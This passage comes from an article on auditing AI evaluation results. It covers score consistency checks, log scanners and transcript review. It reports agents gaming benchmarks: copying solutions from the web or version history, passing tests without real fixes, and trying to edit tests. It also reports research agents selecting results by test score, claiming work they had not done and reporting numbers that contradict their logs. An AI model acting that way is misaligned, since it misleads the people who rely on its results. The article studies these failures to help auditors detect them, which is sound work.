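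*Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (Fazekas and Kovács, 2023) automates this reasoning for 20 common scores. The program goes through every possible number of correctly flagged items and looks for a number of correctly passed items that fits all the reported scores. The method involves no chance, so if nothing fits, either a score is wrong or the reader has misunderstood the test. *mlscorecheck* (2023) describes the accompanying Python package, which also has tests for problems with more than two classes.

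The program requires the method the evaluator used to combine results from several parts of a dataset. In one five-part example from Fazekas and Kovács, precision is 76.1% if the evaluator averages the five scores and 74.6% if the evaluator pools the counts first. When a report doesn't name the method, the reader should try both.

The strongest demonstration concerns medical programs that predict premature birth. One paper reported an accuracy of 94.47%, a recall of 91.39% and a 97.33% success rate on negative cases, using a dataset of 38 positive and 262 negative cases split into five parts. Fazekas and Kovács tried all 918 possible ways to distribute the cases, and none could produce those scores. The paper mentioned adding artificial positive cases to bring the number of positives to 244, and the scores became possible when all 244 were included in the evaluation. The artificial cases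 were therefore probably added before the data was split, which put near-copies of test cases in the training data. Another team had already reached this conclusion by reimplementing 11 such papers, which takes far more work than checking the arithmetic.

In an earlier study, Fazekas and Kovács examined 100 papers on finding blood vessels in eye images. About 30% of the pixels in each image lie outside the circular view of the eye, where there are no vessels. Some papers counted those easy pixels in their scores and others did not, often without saying so, and then ranked their methods against each other. About 30% of the scores were consistent with neither way of counting.

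### Tokens, prices and limits

Suppose the coding example's report gives an average of 400,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens per task, at prices of $2 and $10 per million. That comes to $1 per task, or $500 for the run. A reported total of $150 would need an explanation, such as a discount for repeated input or a count that leaves out failed tasks.

Limits on steps and tokens provide another check on a report's figures. With at most 100 steps per task and 32,000 tokens per reply, no task can use more than 3.2 million output tokens. An average reply length close to the limit is a warning sign that answers were cut off, though an average far below it doesn't rule that out. If replies averaged 31,000 tokens, at most a tenth of them could be shorter than 22,000, so the limit probably cut off many of the others.

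Few reports give enough information for these checks, and none of the agent-benchmark papers that Moghadasi and Ghaderi audited did. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026), which tests programs that look for errors in research papers, has one table that does. The table lists the best program at $0.30 per paper. That program found 71 errors in ten papers, so the cost is 4.2 cents per error, which matches the reported figure.

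### Automated checkers and their error rates

A program called statcheck has checked published psychology results on a large scale. Psychology papers usually print a test statistic, its degrees of freedom (which depend on the sample size) and a p-value. Statcheck recalculates the p-value from the other two numbers, allowing for rounding. For example, a test statistic of 2.0 with 28 degrees of freedom gives a p-value of 0.055, which seems to contradict a reported "p < .05". But the unrounded statistic could have been as high as 2.05, which gives 0.0498, so statcheck accepts the result.

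Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, ran the program statcheck on more than 250,000 results. Half of the papers with usable results had at least one p-value that didn't match its reported test statistic and degrees of freedom, and one in eight had a mismatch that changed whether a result was significant.

Estimates of statcheck's accuracy differ widely. *The validity of the tool “statcheck” in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* (2017) reports that statcheck catches 85.3% to 100% of inconsistencies and correctly clears 96.0% to 100% of consistent results, depending on the settings. Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, cites a reanalysis in which it caught only 52% of inconsistencies. Böschen also shows that small changes in format, such as a semicolon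 in place of a comma, make the program miss a result.

Results that the program fails to read may explain much of this gap. The statcheck website gives an accuracy of 96.2% to 99.9% for results that the program extracts. When Nuijten and colleagues compared it with hand-checking of 49 papers, they found that it extracted only 67.5% of the results. If inconsistent results are as easy to extract as others, statcheck would catch roughly 58% to 68% of all inconsistencies. It can also wrongly flag p-values that researchers have corrected for multiple tests.

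For AI evaluations, statcheck is of little use because it generally can't read tables, where most benchmark scores appear, and few benchmark papers report statistical tests. Language models are more flexible. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker from GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 published AI papers. It flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, mostly in mathematics, with 9.3% in tables and figures. The researchers reviewed 316 flagged mistakes from 60 papers and confirmed 263 (83.2%), but they had chosen papers in which the checker reported at least one serious mistake, so the rate may differ for other papers. The checker also found 60% of the 90 errors they planted in copies of their own papers.

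Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best of 11 systems, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven errors that every system missed were omissions, such as a deleted statement that a paper's authors had reported all their measures. The best system made 512 comments to find its 71 errors. Litvak didn't check whether the other comments were correct, so the rate of false alarms is unknown. Newer models may do better on both tests.

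Given these error rates, a sensible approach is to have a language model collect the scores, item counts and error bars from a long report, and an ordinary script do the arithmetic. A person should then compare every failed check with the original page, because the model may have misread a digit that the report printed correctly.

### What a failed check proves

A failed check proves that the reported numbers and the reader's understanding of the test can't both be right, but it doesn't show which is wrong or why. Of the seven influential papers on skin cancer images that Fazekas and Kovács could test, five contained scores that failed. In three of the five, only a handful of scores failed, possibly because of typing errors. Another paper used an unusual weighting, which was mentioned in the text, and its scores were consistent once Fazekas and Kovács accounted for it.

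The number of scores that fail the check can suggest the cause. If one score in a table of 40 fails, a typing error is likely. If most of them fail, the reader probably has the wrong item count, or the evaluator averaged several runs. When asking the evaluator, it is useful to describe the mismatch without assuming an explanation: "No whole number of correct answers out of 198 gives 73.4%. How many questions and runs does the score cover?"

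Passing every arithmetic check is weak evidence that a score is right. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) distinguishes tests of whether a paper's numbers agree with each other, such as GRIM and statcheck, from tests of whether its claims agree with outside evidence. If a faulty grader accepts 20 wrong answers and the evaluator reports 146 correct out of 198 instead of 126, the score of 73.7% still passes the granularity check, and someone has to read the graded answers to find the error.

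## Checking logs, graders and code

An auditor who has the logs of a run can find faults that can't be found by arithmetic alone, such as a grader that accepts wrong answers. The auditor starts with the easiest checks, which are to confirm that the records are complete, recompute the score, regrade the outputs and compare the code with the report. Reading transcripts and building scanners to search the rest is worthwhile only after those checks are done.

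### Complete records and a recomputed score

The manifest for the coding example lists 500 task identifiers and a hash of the logs. The auditor recalculates the hash, then checks that each identifier appears exactly once in the logs. A missing identifier may belong to a crashed task that the evaluator dropped. A duplicate may be a second attempt at a failed task. If the evaluator counted the better attempt, 60% is not the single-attempt pass rate the report describes.

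A matching hash shows only that nobody changed the files after the evaluator calculated it. An evaluator who deleted ten failures beforehand would pass this check. The host's bill provides some independent evidence of how many attempts were made. At 400,000 input tokens per task, a run of 500 tasks should use about 200 million. If the bill shows 300 million after subtracting the tuning runs, about 250 attempts are missing from the logs.

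Gaps inside a log can also hide cheating. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) used a language model to look for cheating in runs of PostTrainBench, which has agents train other models. It flagged 10 of the 11 runs in which PostTrainBench's own auditors had found cheating. It missed the other one because the log didn't include the script that built the training data.

In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) filter out incomplete runs before analysing the rest. An auditor should count those runs first, because leaving out tasks that crashed or hit a limit can raise the score.

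The auditor first recomputes the score by applying the report's counting rule to the stored grading decisions, which catches counting errors. The auditor then reruns the original tests on the saved code. Any changed result points to an unstable test or environment. To find tests that are stable but wrong, the auditor needs a different grader, such as new tests or a programmer who reads the code. When the grader is a language model, the auditor can repeat the grading with the same model and with another one. In *Open-Endedness Bench*, the median change in a record's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.04 with the same model and 0.08 with a different one. Such changes partly cancel out in an average over many records, unless one model is consistently stricter.

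Next, the auditor compares the code with the described method. The quickest way is to list every difference between the evaluator's code and the benchmark's official version, then look up each one in the report. Retries, time limits and crash handling deserve particular attention. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* describes three problems that such a comparison can uncover. One company changed the time limits and said it didn't know this was against the rules. The same company later stored encrypted solutions inside its agent's program, and apologised. Another company uploaded the tests along with its agent, which it said was an accident. Terminal-Bench now requires logs for every passing run.

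Logs can also reveal undocumented differences in settings. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, was running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. CAISI reports in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* that it learned this from transcripts the others had posted, because the benchmark's documentation didn't clearly specify either setting.

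### Which transcripts to read

Few auditors have time to read 500 transcripts in full. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading some from each score category and from a range of lengths, and looking at only the start and end of others. They also list kinds of runs that are especially likely to reveal a problem:

| Runs to pick | What they may reveal |
|---|---|
| Successes with suspiciously few steps | An unintended shortcut |
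| Hard tasks solved by an agent that fails easier ones | A shortcut, or a task whose difficulty is mislabelled |
| Runs that end close to a step or message limit | Faulty tools or poor task design |
| Runs with tool errors | Missing software or a misconfigured sandbox |
| Tasks with very different results across attempts | Unstable grading, or an agent near the limit of its ability |
| Scores just above or below the pass mark | Doubtful grading decisions |

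Targeted reading is good for finding problems but can't show how common they are. If 8 of the 20 shortest successes in the coding example were copied, that would not mean 40% of all 300 were. Estimating the rate requires a random sample or a scanner with known error rates.

### Agents that pass without doing the task

Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator implemented it, with or without intent to deceive. The two types are *solution contamination*, where the agent gets hold of the answer during the test, and *grader gaming*, where it satisfies the grader without doing what the task intended. CAISI used a scanner to search its old logs for both, and people confirmed every successful case.

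| Benchmark | Successful cheating found | Share of logs, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (40 security challenges) | Found solutions online: GPT-5 three times, o3 once | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (498 tasks) | Looked up later versions of the code: o3 twice | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (498 tasks) | Passed the tests without a real fix: o4-mini on five tasks | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (15 tasks) | Caused the required effect without using the intended vulnerability: several models | 4.8% |

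The percentages pool all the models, so they understate the effect on some. The five cases of passing tests without a real fix all came from o4-mini and inflated its score by about 1 point.

Failed attempts were much more common. All 14 models that CAISI checked on Cybench tried at least once to guess the secret text that proves a challenge solved, and none succeeded. Attempts to edit the tests on SWE-bench Verified also failed, because the system restores the original tests before scoring. Failed attempts don't inflate a score, so Kirgis and colleagues recommend counting suspicious behaviour separately for passes and failures.

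Newer models also try to cheat. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, every model tested tried to cheat in some cybersecurity runs. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates of attempted cheating over 475 runs per model, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and as far as it knows, no successful cheating has inflated them.

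Access to the answers can have a large effect on scores. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit for the company Scale AI of 3,810 passing runs on five public benchmarks. The audit counted a pass as a *violation* only if the log showed how the agent bypassed the task, that the agent did so knowingly, and that the bypass affected the grade. Claude Fable 5 passed 52 of 70 tasks from SWE-bench Pro and the later Fable 5.1 passed 36, but 39 of Fable 5's passes were violations, compared with 4 of Fable 5.1's. Without violations, Fable 5.1 had more passes than Fable 5, 32 to 13.

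OpenAI's models show a similar pattern on SWE-bench Pro. Luo and colleagues found violations on 71 of the 104 tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol passed and on none of the 96 that GPT-6 Astra passed. Most violations involved solutions left in a project's version history. The researchers did not standardise access to that history or to the internet, so a change in access may explain part of the drop. On MCP Atlas, a test of tool use, no model's violation rate exceeded 4%.

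GPT-5.1 Codex passed 104 SWE-bench Pro tasks, but 29 of those passes were undeserved. They came from weak graders, and there was too little evidence that the agent had exploited anything.

A test's design can limit cheating. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 26 long engineering tasks and graded the submissions in a separate environment that the agents could not reach. Language models read all 2,912 runs, and people checked each finding that counted. They found attempts to cheat in 38 runs, or 1.3%. Eight of these runs had earned points, which Cole and colleagues set to zero. This lowered no model's average by more than 0.13 points and changed no rankings.

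Developers can run similar checks on their own results. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) discloses that all four of its agent benchmarks exposed solutions through version history or web search. The developer removed the history and offered the fixes to the benchmarks' maintainers. It also checked its own runs with a scanner and by hand, and found no significant cheating.

### Agents that fail for reasons unrelated to ability

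Logs also reveal scores that are too low. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examined 6,390 transcripts from safety tests and found refusals and faulty tool use.

Faulty tasks have the same effect. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Repairing them raised scores by up to 12 points across 19 agents but barely changed the ranking. The original scores were therefore still useful for choosing between agents, but they understated what the agents could do. Buchanan and colleagues also found that changing the scaffold around the same OpenAI model cut its accuracy by up to 29.9 points. The gap closed when the model had more time for each task, so it had been running into the time limit.

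An auditor might find such faults by reading the tasks alone, but logs help. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) found that an automated auditor flagged more faults when it could also see the agents' logs. On most of the benchmarks compared, it flagged at least as many tasks that agents had passed as it did without the logs, so it was not simply flagging tasks because agents had failed them.

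### The τ-Bench Airline case

Kirgis and colleagues demonstrate the whole method on τ-Bench Airline. In each of its 50 tasks, an agent talks with a simulated customer, looks up and changes bookings in a database, and must follow the airline's written policy. The researchers used logs from 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

They first looked for tasks with success rates below 5% and tasks on which the more capable agents did relatively worse. Both patterns suggest a faulty task, since an agent that behaves correctly will keep failing if the answer key contradicts the policy it was told to follow.

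The researchers then turned their findings into a rubric for failed runs. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used it to judge whether the agent had followed the written policy and done what the customer reasonably wanted. If the agent had done both, the models judged whether the failure came from the answer key, the database or ambiguous instructions. The researchers checked every task by hand.

Of the 25 tasks they judged faulty, nine had answer keys that conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. In one task, a passenger's date of birth differed between the answer key and the database. In another, the tool for upgrading a seat changed the price but not the cabin.

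If the agents' true average for passing a task five times out of five is 40.0%, as measured without these tasks, the original 20.8% was too low by 19.2 points, nearly half the true figure. This assumes the agents would do as well on repaired versions of the 25 tasks as on the others, but some of those tasks might be hard even without their faults. The rubric also covered only failures, so it could not identify tasks where the grader accepted wrong answers, and correcting those would lower the score.

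People don't fully agree on which tasks are faulty, either. A team at Amazon had separately checked the same 50 tasks and flagged 24, of which 20 were also on Kirgis and colleagues' list. The language models agreed with that list less well:

| Judge | Faulty tasks flagged (of 25) | Sound tasks wrongly flagged (of 25) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 23 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24 | 9 |

These judges help narrow down what a person has to read, but deleting every task they flag would throw out many sound ones.

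The logs also showed a difference between agents that the scores did not. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent to break the policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper credit, refund or upgrade, which would matter to an airline choosing between them.

### Building and validating a scanner

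A scanner checks every log for the same thing. The simplest kind searches for fixed text, which works well for standard error messages but poorly for behaviour that models describe in varied ways. Dubois and colleagues ran Cybench ten times and got unexpectedly low scores. After reading some of the transcripts, they suspected that refusals were the cause. A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" found a few refusals but missed clear ones that were worded differently. They replaced the search with a language model that sorted each transcript into one of four categories, from no refusal to complete refusal.

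On 400 labelled samples, the scanner scored 0.998 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, and chose the right category 99.0% of the time. Those figures are probably optimistic for other uses, because refusals are fairly easy to recognise and one researcher supplied the labels. After seeing the results, the team widened one category to include agents that gave up and declared the task unsolvable, then retested the scanner on the same samples, though new ones would have been a fairer test. The paper advises revalidating a scanner whenever the model changes, but it lists GPT-5 as the scanner and attributes the scores to Sonnet 4.

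CAISI recommends starting with a scanner that flags too much, since people can dismiss false alarms but won't see the cases it misses. Its scanners became more reliable when CAISI gave them the intended solution and told them whether the run had passed. CAISI also combined the verdicts of several models, and asked each for the message numbers where a person could check the finding.

Validating a log scanner requires labels for both flagged and unflagged logs, because checking only the flagged ones measures false alarms but not missed cases. The people labeling the logs shouldn't see the scanner's results first.

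Small validation sets leave a lot of uncertainty. *Open-Endedness Bench* reports detecting 10 of 11 known cheating runs, which is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from 62% to 98%. Luo and colleagues had two people label 39 runs as legitimate, undeserved or violations. The two agreed on 31, and the scanner matched them on all 31. But those were the clearer cases, and the result doesn't show how accurate the scanner is on the eight they disagreed about.

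### Correcting the 300-of-500 score

Suppose a scanner for copied solutions flags 36 of the coding example's 300 successes, or 12%. Its *sensitivity*, the share of copied solutions it flags, is 0.80. Its *specificity*, the share of legitimate solutions it leaves unflagged, is 0.95. Some of the 36 are false alarms, and the scanner has missed some copied solutions, so subtracting 36 from 300 would not correctly count the legitimate successes.

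If r is the true share of copied solutions, the scanner should flag 0.80r + 0.05(1 − r) of the successes. Setting this equal to 0.12 and solving for r gives a formula that epidemiologists also use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

True share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 ÷ 0.75, or about 9.3%. So about 28 successes were copied, and the score drops from 60% to 54.4% (272 of 500). As a check, the scanner would catch about 22 of the 28 and wrongly flag about 14 of the 272 legitimate successes, for a total of 36 flags.

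The size of the error bar depends on which sources of uncertainty it includes. The table assumes that people measured the scanner's sensitivity on 50 copied solutions and its specificity on 200 legitimate ones, all from earlier runs.

| Uncertainty included | Copied solutions (95% interval) | Corrected score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance errors by the scanner on these 300 successes | 17 to 39 | 52.2% to 56.6% |
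| The same, plus uncertainty about its sensitivity and specificity | 12 to 44 | 51.2% to 57.6% |
| The same, plus the choice of the 500 tasks | Not applicable | 49% to 60% |

Specificity matters most when copying is rare, because most successes are then legitimate and even a low false-alarm rate produces many false flags. If the true specificity were 0.90, the estimate would fall to about 9 copied solutions. At 0.88, false alarms would account for all 36 flags. The corrected estimate can therefore be far too high if the scanner was validated on one model's logs and raises more false alarms on another's.

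Reading the 36 flagged transcripts removes most of this problem. If people confirm that 22 were copied, the auditor only has to allow for copied transcripts that weren't flagged, and 22 ÷ 0.80 again gives about 28.

The auditor still has to decide how to count the copied solutions. Counting them as failures gives 54.4%, which may be too low because the model could have solved some of those tasks without copying. Excluding them gives 57.6% (272 of 472). The choice mattered far more when METR (2026) tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours with cheating counted as failure, 71 hours with those runs excluded and over 270 hours with cheating counted as success. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it considered none of the three figures robust.

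If auditors check only the successful runs, any corrections they make can only lower the score. A fair audit also checks the failed runs for refusals, broken tools and correct work that the grader rejected.

### Cost, secrecy and hidden reasoning

Kirgis and colleagues argue that reading a log costs much less than producing it, because an agent processes its growing transcript again at every step, while a scanner needs to read it only a few times. This is their reply to the objection that the money would be better spent on more runs or tasks. In the coding example, suppose the average task took 20 steps and its transcript grew steadily to 40,000 tokens. The agent would process about 400,000 input tokens, ten times as many as a scanner reading the transcript once. At $2 per million tokens, scanning all 500 logs would cost about $40, compared with $500 for the run. Human labelling may cost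 more than the scanning, but evaluators can store and reuse the labels.

Critics also note that a scanner is itself a language model and may be as unreliable as the agents it checks. Kirgis and colleagues answer that looking for one behaviour in a finished transcript is much easier than carrying out a long task. The results from their own judges support this only in part, because the judges missed few faulty tasks but wrongly flagged many sound ones. An auditor can still use such a scanner if its error rates are known.

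Logs may contain personal data or trade secrets, such as a developer's prompts. Kirgis and colleagues propose removing identifying details and giving independent evaluators controlled access to the rest. CAISI suggests that evaluators who can't release everything publish logs for a representative subset of tasks, or at least describe their configuration and how they reviewed the transcripts.

Publishing logs can also leak test questions and answers into future training data. Cole and colleagues put a *canary string*, a distinctive piece of text, in every log they release so that developers can filter the logs out. This works only if developers do the filtering, so controlled access is safer for a private test. Open logs have been useful for public tasks. CAISI notes that when users discovered that SWE-bench exposed later fixes, they could check the published logs to assess the effect on the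 leaderboard.

Auditors often can't see a model's full reasoning, and AISI couldn't for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Where it did have full access, models often didn't mention the cheating in their reasoning, and when asked afterwards, they said it was wrong in less than half of cases. Commands, opened files and submitted code are better evidence. Auditors only need to know that a solution was copied to correct the score, even though this evidence may not prove that the model knew it was breaking a rule. A solution memorised in training is harder to detect because the model can write it without looking anything up, so the log may look like honest work.

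## Auditing evaluations and research carried out by AI agents

In the cases so far, people designed the evaluation and agents only took it. Agents can now choose the test, write the code, run the experiments and write the report themselves. Suppose a company asks an agent to measure how well a model repairs software, and the agent reports a 60% pass rate. The agent may have tried ten prompts and kept the best, or abandoned a run that was going badly and started again. A human evaluator who did this could answer questions about it. If the agent's report leaves it out, the agent has taken an undisclosed shortcut, whatever its reasons, and nobody at the company knows, including the person who signs the report.

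Most of the evidence comes from agents that carry out research. These agents face the same choices as evaluators, and their reports can omit the same things.

### Four failures in two automated research systems

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tests Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that take a machine-learning project from an idea to a finished paper. The researchers invented a task so that it could not have appeared in either system's training data. Each item is a row of colored shapes, and a program has to learn a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting rows, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth shape is red". They used the task to look for four failures.

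**Choosing easy benchmarks.** Each system had to pick four datasets from a list of 20 with meaningless names. The list gave each dataset's previous best score, which was higher for easier datasets. The AI Scientist v2 made 47.1% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18.0% when the list left out the scores. Agent Laboratory's choices did not depend on difficulty. In 82.4% of the 945 runs in which it made a choice, it took the first four datasets on the list, although the order changed at random between runs.

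To check whether The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory used test labels in training, the researchers flipped 20% or 30% of those labels. A program that had learned the rule perfectly would then score only about 80% or 70%, and a much higher score would suggest that the system had trained on the test labels. Neither system did so in its 20 runs, but both sometimes changed the data. The AI Scientist v2 used a sample of the data or made up new data in five runs, and it scored 100% in three of them. Agent Laboratory made such changes in two runs and disclosed them in neither paper. One of those two runs scored 66%, close to the 70% expected of a perfect program, so the score did not reveal the change.

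**Reporting the more flattering metric.** The researchers gave both systems two equally valid measures of accuracy, one giving more weight to rows with many different shapes and the other to rows with many colors. They then corrupted the test labels so that one measure came out lower. Neither system consistently favored the higher one. In all 20 runs where the instructions listed the shape measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure, even when it was lower. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither measure in 16 of 40 runs and used others, such as training loss.

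**Selecting by test score.** Both systems produce several candidate experiments and use a language model to choose which one to pursue. The researchers gave this step five candidates that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data, then reversed the order of only the test scores. A sound selection step does not use test scores, so its choices should have stayed the same.

| Candidate chosen (200 trials per condition) | Agent Laboratory | The AI Scientist v2 |
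|---|---|---|
| Best in training, original test scores | 78.5% | 82.0% |
| Best in training, reversed test scores | 43.5% | 31.5% |
| Worst in training, original test scores | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Worst in training, reversed test scores | 10.0% | 49.0% |

Selecting candidates by test score inflates the result, just as publishing the best of ten model variants does, and a reader who sees only the finished paper can't tell how many candidates there were.

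Both systems ran on old models, so these rates are weak evidence about current agents. But the selection problem comes partly from the systems' design, because the step that makes the choice has access to the test scores. A better model might make the same mistake, but a developer can prevent it by hiding the test scores until the final run.

### Auditing with and without the records

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah then measured how well an automated auditor could detect these failures. For each of the four failures, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had the failure. The auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, first judged each project from the paper alone, then from the paper, logs and code.

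| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 51.4% | 74.0% |
| Faulty projects flagged | 47.0% | 78.3% |
| Sound projects wrongly flagged | 44.3% | 30.0% |

With the paper alone, the auditor did about as well as chance. Adding the records helped a lot, but the false alarms would be a serious problem in practice, where fewer than half of projects may have a given failure. If 100 of 1,000 projects had it, the auditor would flag about 78 of those and 270 of the other 900, so more than three quarters of its flags would be wrong. An auditor with these error rates can help decide which projects a person should read, but it shouldn't make the final judgment.

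The test may also overstate the benefit of the records. Some failures were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the researchers added them by hand. To create data leakage, for example, they edited the code and the logs, so an auditor who had only the paper could find little evidence of it. Accuracy rose most for leakage, from 45.5% to 80.0%, but it also rose from 53.5% to 70.0% for selection by test score, which both systems did on their own. The researchers recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with every AI-generated paper. They tested logs and code only together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

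### Integrity defects in 114 of 135 papers

More recent agents also write reports that don't match their work. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents on 15 open research problems in fields such as quantum computing and materials science. Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed follow-ups to their own papers and set the conditions a good follow-up had to meet. The agents received the original paper, its code and data, and written rules of conduct. One rule was that every number in the new paper must trace to an entry in the logs.

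Each problem had a list of integrity criteria covering faults that would make a paper untrustworthy whatever its results. GPT-6 Astra inspected each paper with its code and logs four times. A paper passed a criterion only if at least three of the four inspections agreed that it did. A paper that failed any criterion had an integrity defect, and 114 of the 135 papers did. The table shows the kinds of defect, and a paper can have several.

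| Defect | Papers |
|---|---|
| The paper and the code don't match | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the records | 85 |
| The agent claimed work it had not done | 68 |
| The agent used held-out data during development | 23 |
| Comparisons or conclusions are misleading | 21 |
| Results for the baseline method are wrong | 15 |
| The agent typed results into the code and presented them as computed | 2 |

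This definition is strict. *Beyond fabrication*, which reanalyses the same papers, counts 2,376 verdicts on individual criteria, about 18 per paper, and about 80% of them were passes. But the defective papers failed about four criteria each on average, and 104 papers would still have failed if passing 90% of the criteria had been enough, so the high failure rate doesn't depend on single slips. Many of the defects are undramatic. For example, one agent reported 400 rounds of training when its logs showed 320, and another reported ten repeated runs when it had done nine.

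Eleven of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers had no defect, compared with 6 of GPT-5.6 Sol's, 4 of Claude Opus 5.5's, and none of the other six agents'. Because GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, *Beyond fabrication* tested for favoritism by having Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the papers again. Claude Opus 5.5 also found the fewest faults in papers by OpenAI's agents, but it passed 12 of the 30, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6. The ranking of the developers is therefore better supported than the exact count of 114 papers with defects.

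Lee and colleagues checked the automated grading against the scientists' opinions of some papers. The two agreed in all 41 cases on whether a paper had achieved its goal. But the scientists received the papers without the logs, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether the automated judge was right when it found that a number contradicted the logs.

### Real numbers from the wrong run

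Invented results and real results with the wrong label need different checks. *Beyond fabrication* traced 211 reported results from the agents' papers by hand and found 53 without proper support. Of these, 47 appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. For example, one agent presented a standard deviation as an average error. The other six were missing from the files, though the agents may have calculated some of them without saving them.

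Searching the files for a reported number is therefore a poor test of whether it is supported. In the two samples, 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers passed this test. One agent reported a result of 0.1000, which occurs 24 times in its files, but the closest match was a setting.

The researchers wrote a program that also checks where each number came from, in three steps:

1. It finds every value in the result files that rounds to the reported number.
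2. It compares the words around the number in the paper with the label on each value. An entropy of 0.8749 bits, for instance, matches a value of 0.87487 labelled "half_chain_entropy_bits".
3. It repeats the search with ten slightly different numbers, and certifies the original only if it fits better than all ten.

People agreed with the program on 78 of the 85 numbers it certified. But it certified only about a third of the properly supported numbers, and more than half of those it left uncertified were properly supported. A missing certificate is therefore a reason to check a number, not evidence that it is wrong. A language model given the same task recognised nearly all the supported numbers but accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the program accepted 7.

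### How the layout of records affects an audit

Complete records are of limited use if the auditor can't find the relevant part. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, compared the records of three systems that each built a program to classify variable stars. Their own system, DiscoveryAgent, saves the question, code and result of every step together in a checkpoint. Kosmos, another research system, leaves 50 bundles of notebooks, transcripts and output files. The third, a general coding agent, leaves one large folder of logs, code and data.

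The researchers took 50 claims from each system's report and falsified 25 of them to make the results look better. GPT-5.6 Sol then looked for the false claims. They repeated this with five different selections of claims. GPT-5.6 Sol's F1 score was 0.965 out of 1 with DiscoveryAgent's records and lower with the other two systems' records. Two other versions of GPT-5.6 did almost as well with DiscoveryAgent's records, but their accuracy fell more with the other systems' records. With the reports alone, GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 0.14 and 0.32.

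The errors the auditor missed help explain the difference. One false claim put the share of stars with a certain kind of data at 58.7% instead of 44.3%. Three of six audits missed it, because the summary in Kosmos's records pointed to another file for the true value instead of stating it. In another case, the researchers deleted a warning that the coding agent had used the same data to choose its model and to evaluate it. All three audits missed the deletion, because the evidence was spread across separate experiments.

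The comparison has weaknesses. The team tested its own system, and the three systems did different work, so their records differ in content as well as layout. A cleaner test would arrange the records of a single run in each of the three layouts.

Queen and colleagues also gave eight people an hour to find planted errors in an AI-written paper. The four who had only the paper and code found an average of 0.25 errors each. The four who also had the checkpoints and an AI assistant to search them found an average of 3.5. The difference is large, but the sample was small, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the checkpoints from that of the assistant.

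Checkpoints can also make a fault easier to repair. In one project, an audit showed that DiscoveryAgent had downloaded held-out test data despite instructions not to. The team found the round when this happened, restored the checkpoint from the end of round 5, blocked the download addresses and continued. Without the checkpoint, the team might have had to discard the whole project.

### A checklist for agent-run evaluations

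These findings suggest four requirements for anyone who delegates an evaluation to an agent. The middle column applies them to the coding example.

| Requirement | In the 300-of-500 run | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| A decision record | A dated plan saved before the first run, then each change with its reason | Whether the agent made a choice before or after seeing results |
| Every experiment, including discarded ones | All ten prompts tried on the tuning tasks, and any crashed or abandoned runs | How many attempts the reported result was chosen from |
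| A link from each number to its source | From "60%" to the results file, the script and the commit | Whether the number comes from the run the report describes |
| A separate auditor | A person or another agent that had no part in the run or the report | Whether the work matches the original instructions |

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of 24 AI research systems, found released code for 83% of them, a stated number of attempts and selection rule for 67%, and random seeds or execution traces for only 38%.

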